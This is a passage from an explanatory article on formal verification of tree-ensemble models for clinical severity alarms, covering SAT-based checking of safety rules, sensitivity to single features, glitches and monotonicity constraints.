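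Clinicians graded each event from 1 (mild) to 4 (severe), and Gisolfi counted grades 3 and 4 as high severity. In the research group's experience, experts disagree on about 30% of cases. Gisolfi therefore trained one model on a doctor's labels and another on a nurse's labels for the same 837 records. Each model has ten trees of up to ten levels, with at least ten records in every leaf. The two models detected similar shares of high-severity events over a range of false-alarm rates.

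These models are voting ensembles, in which the majority of the trees decides. A leaf votes for the alarm if the share of high-severity records in it is at least T, an adjustable alarm threshold. Gisolfi's tool, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA), turns the model into a formula for a SAT solver, which handles only yes-or-no variables and lacks the arithmetic of the SMT solvers described earlier. The formula's variables represent the comparisons in the trees and the leaves' votes, and further clauses count the votes.

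To check the blood-oxygen rule, TEA adds to the formula the conditions that blood oxygen is at most 75% and that the ensemble predicts low severity. Any solution describes a patient whose severity the ensemble would underestimate. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the ensemble follows the rule.

### The highest threshold that satisfies every rule

Lowering T can turn votes against the alarm into votes for it, but never the reverse, so a model that follows a rule at one threshold also follows it at every lower one. TEA tries 50 thresholds, chosen to give false-alarm rates from 1% to 100%, and records the highest at which each of the six rules holds. The lowest of these six thresholds satisfies all the rules with the fewest false alarms.

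The table shows the limits for each model. Gisolfi searched only for patients within either 0.08 or 0.25 standard deviations (SD) of those in the training data.

| Alarm required if | Doctor's labels, 0.08 SD | Doctor's labels, 0.25 SD | Nurse's labels, 0.08 SD | Nurse's labels, 0.25 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen ≤ 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Heart rate ≤ 20 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
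| Heart rate > 130 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Respiratory rate > 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Blood oxygen ≤ 85% and respiratory rate > 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Diastolic pressure > 100 and systolic > 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither model can satisfy all six rules unless the threshold T is 0, which makes the model raise the alarm for everyone. Gisolfi points out that such a system is effectively no longer in use. Without the blood-pressure rule, the model trained on the nurse's labels could use a threshold of 0.27 in the narrower search. The model trained on the doctor's labels would still need a threshold of 0, because at any higher threshold tested it can miss a patient whose blood oxygen is 75% or lower.

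The fifth rule is redundant, since every patient it covers also has a respiratory rate above 30 and so comes under the fourth.

The models differ most for heart rates above 130. Some trees in the doctor-labelled model may reach a low-severity leaf without testing heart rate. Gisolfi suggests the doctor may have judged the patient's overall state, while the nurse relied on simpler, more consistent criteria. The experiment had only one doctor and one nurse, so it can't show whether the difference is between professions or just between two people.

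### Searching only for plausible patients

Without the limit on the search, neither model satisfies any of the six rules. A solver can combine values that no patient could have, such as a diastolic pressure above the systolic one. TEA therefore requires every value to be close to the corresponding value in a single training record. A wider search can find more counterexamples, so the thresholds in the table stay the same or fall as the limit grows from 0.08 to 0.25 SD.

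This restriction can make a rule hold only because the search includes no patient who meets the rule's condition. That seems to happen with the rule for heart rates of 20 or lower, since the heart-rate axis in Gisolfi's plot of the narrower search starts above 25. A hospital can detect this by first using the solver to look for any patient who meets the condition, whatever the model predicts.

The restriction also leaves out most future patients. If a model used ten independent, normally distributed features, a new patient would have about a one-in-400,000 chance of being within 0.25 SD of at least one of the 837 training records on all ten. Real vital signs are correlated, which raises the chance, but a patient in an unusually dangerous state is still among the least likely to have a close match. Gisolfi proposes either warning staff that such a patient has no guarantee or running the verifier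 again around the new record.

Explicit constraints are a better way to exclude impossible patients, because they leave unusual ones in. For example, the solver can require systolic pressure to exceed diastolic pressure and keep each value within a range that clinicians consider possible. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, a paper on ground movement in earthquakes, uses similar ranges, which contain all but two of its 7,291 sites.

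### Safety rules for summed scores

A boosted ensemble adds up scores instead of counting votes, so the verifier has to find the lowest total score that any patient covered by the rule can have. The model follows the rule if that total still triggers the alarm. One minimisation per rule therefore gives the highest cut-off at which the model follows the rule, without trying 50 settings. An integer program or Veritas can do the minimisation.

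For the rule "if glucose exceeds 200, predict diabetes", the lowest total in the worked ensemble is −0.2, which occurs whenever BMI is 30 or less. To follow the rule, the hospital would have to predict diabetes for every total of −0.2 or higher. But everyone with a glucose above 126 and a BMI of 30 or less has that same total, so the hospital would have to predict diabetes for all of them too.

The hospital could instead add an override that predicts diabetes whenever glucose exceeds 200. This guarantees that the rule holds and changes predictions only for patients above 200. Gisolfi sees an advantage in tuning the threshold because it makes such checks on the output unnecessary. For rules this simple, though, an override causes fewer false alarms and is easier to inspect. Verification is still worthwhile as a test of the model, because a model that misses patients with a blood oxygen of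 75% may also miss those at 76%, whom the override doesn't cover.

### Can one feature decide the prediction?

A hospital may want to prove that certain features, such as insurance type or a column that staff often fill in wrongly, can never change a prediction on their own. Ahmad and colleagues call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if two possible patients who differ only in those features get opposite predictions. Testing for sensitivity resembles an L0 check, but it applies to named features and covers all possible patients at once.

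To ignore trivial flips, such as one from 51% to 49%, they require one patient's predicted probability to be at least 0.5 + p and the other's at most 0.5 − p. Their experiments use p = 0.15, so one probability must be at least 65% (a score of +0.62) and the other at most 35% (a score of −0.62). The ensemble in the worked example is sensitive to BMI if any flip counts, because a BMI above 30 raises the score from −0.2 to +0.4 when glucose is above 126. It is not sensitive at p = 0.15, because no score reaches +0.62.

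Varshney and colleagues proved that checking sensitivity to a single feature is NP-hard even for stumps, whose robustness under an L∞ budget is easy to verify. The verifier has to consider two patients who differ only in that feature, and choose their shared values so that the total is close enough to zero for the feature to change its sign. With stumps on many other features, this amounts to finding numbers in a list that add up to a target.

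Ahmad and colleagues use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which can add up leaf scores because they give each yes-or-no variable a whole-number weight. They scale the scores and round them in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find. A "not sensitive" verdict is therefore always correct, but a reported pair may fall short of the required scores by about 0.1 at their settings. On a diabetes model with 20 trees, their tool averaged about 6 seconds per feature, compared with 57 for an SMT solver and 198 for Veritas, although Veritas had the harder task of finding the largest possible difference in score.

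The two patients in a sensitive pair may be unlike anyone in the data. The tool by Varshney and colleagues, which also handles larger ensembles and more than two classes, looks for realistic pairs in two ways. The first is to choose the pair whose values are most common in the training data, treating the features as independent. If no sensitive pair exists, the search still proves this for every possible patient. However, treating weight and BMI as independent could make an impossible combination look ordinary. The second is to exclude regions that contain no training records. This accounts for how features occur together, but the proof no longer covers the excluded regions.

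A single sensitive pair also doesn't show how widespread the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the sensitive regions. A region combines one interval between neighbouring thresholds from each feature, and it is sensitive if moving the chosen features across a limited number of thresholds changes the score by more than a set amount. The worked ensemble has six regions, from three glucose intervals and two BMI intervals. Crossing the BMI threshold always changes the score by 0.6, so all six regions are sensitive at a set amount of 0.5, although the prediction flips in only four.

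Their tool, XCount, estimates the count by sampling. In the experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true number. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the next best method. It finished fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds. Naik and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, which penalises complex trees during training, reduced the number of sensitive regions in models of income with almost no effect on accuracy.

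A hospital shouldn't read the count as a share of its patients. The region for glucose between 121 and 126 counts as much as the one for all values above 126, and some regions may contain no patients. Weighting each region by its number of patients would give a more useful figure.

### Glitches

For the patient in the first section with a BMI of 31, either a rise or a fall in glucose could flip the prediction. As glucose rises, the prediction changes from diabetes to no diabetes at 121, where Tree 2 lowers the score, and back to diabetes at 126, where Tree 1 raises it.

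Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this pattern a glitch in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, and measure its size by dividing the smaller of the two jumps in the score by the distance over which both occur. Here, jumps of 1.0 and 1.2 occur within a range just over 5 mg/dL wide, so the size is about 0.2 per mg/dL. Dividing by the distance separates abrupt reversals from gradual ones, which can be correct. For example, very low and very high potassium are both dangerous, so a model should predict high risk at each end and lower risk in between.

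Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in how an XGBoost model for breast cancer responds to a feature that measures dents in the outlines of cells. More dents usually mean a higher risk of cancer, but the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again over a tiny range of the feature's values. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the solver had chosen the values of all the other features, so there may be no real patient with that combination.

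Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with an integer program that uses three copies of the record, one for each point of the glitch. They also prove that limiting how fast a model's output can change limits the size of its glitches, so robust training should help. In an ordinary diabetes model, the program found glitches in all eight features. In a robustly trained model, it found them in six, and the largest was about a fifth the size of the largest in the ordinary model.

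They also state that a glitch needs two trees that split on the same feature. This is true for stumps, but one deeper tree can cause a glitch by splitting on the feature twice. Large-spread training, which keeps the thresholds of different trees apart, would therefore prevent narrow glitches between trees but not within a single tree.

### Monotonicity constraints and their cost

A monotonicity constraint makes a model's score move in only one direction as a feature rises, so a model with this constraint on glucose has no glucose glitches. XGBoost can enforce the constraint during training by rejecting splits that would break it, so it would not build Tree 2.

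If every tree is monotone in a feature, so is their sum. The earthquake study used this to check 100 trees one at a time, which took 0.6 seconds. Checking the whole ensemble at once took 480 seconds. The tree-by-tree check is sound, but it can reject a monotone ensemble, because another tree can cancel out the drop in a tree that breaks the constraint.

Monotonicity also makes other proofs easier. If the score is monotone in every feature, it is highest within an L∞ bound when each value is at the riskier end of its allowed range, so a single prediction at that point shows whether a "no diabetes" result can flip. For a safety rule, the verifier sets each value to the least risky one the rule allows and checks whether the model still raises the alarm.

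A monotone model may not be robust or follow safety rules. Without Tree 2, the worked ensemble is monotone, but its prediction for the patient with a glucose of 124 and a BMI of 25 is no longer robust. The constraint controls the direction in which blood oxygen affects the score but not the size of the effect, so reassuring values for everything else may still outweigh a reading of 75%.

The earthquake study found the same problem and a large loss of accuracy. Constraints on three of the four features reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. Always predicting "no movement" would score about 58%. The constrained model followed the rule that stronger shaking must not lower the predicted risk, but it broke the other three rules, including one that it should never predict movement where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. A different type of boosted model, with constraints on all four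 features, followed three of the four rules and had an accuracy of 67.2%.

These results come from one earthquake and four features, so the loss of accuracy on clinical data could be very different. It should be small where the true relationship is monotone and the model departs from it only because of noise. It will be large where the relationship changes direction. Gisolfi's rules require an alarm both for heart rates of 20 or lower and for those above 130. A model whose predicted risk could only rise with heart rate would have to raise the alarm at every heart rate to follow the first rule. One solution is to replace heart rate with two features, how far it is below normal and how far above, and let the predicted risk only rise with each.

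### Who decides that a rule is clinically right?

A proof can show that a model follows a rule, but clinicians have to decide whether the rule is right. Gisolfi wants them to set limits that the model must not cross, and accepts that they might relax a rule to reduce false alarms. The earthquake study similarly leaves the exact thresholds to local engineers.

The fault could lie with the blood-pressure rule instead of the models. Doctors usually speak of a hypertensive crisis at pressures above about 180/120 mmHg, so a patient at 155/105 may not need urgent care. The labels were grades of how unstable a patient's circulation was, and the doctor and the nurse may both have considered such patients mild cases.

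Errors can also occur in writing down the rule. Gisolfi's list of rules requires an alarm for heart rates of 130 or lower, although the results and discussion use rates above 130. A solver would have checked the misprinted rule just as rigorously, and a model that followed it would raise the alarm for most patients.

Before running a verifier, a hospital can check each rule against its labelled records. If experienced clinicians often graded patients covered by the rule as low severity, the rule and the labels conflict, and a model that learns the labels well will break the rule. The clinicians should resolve that conflict before anyone adjusts the alarm threshold.
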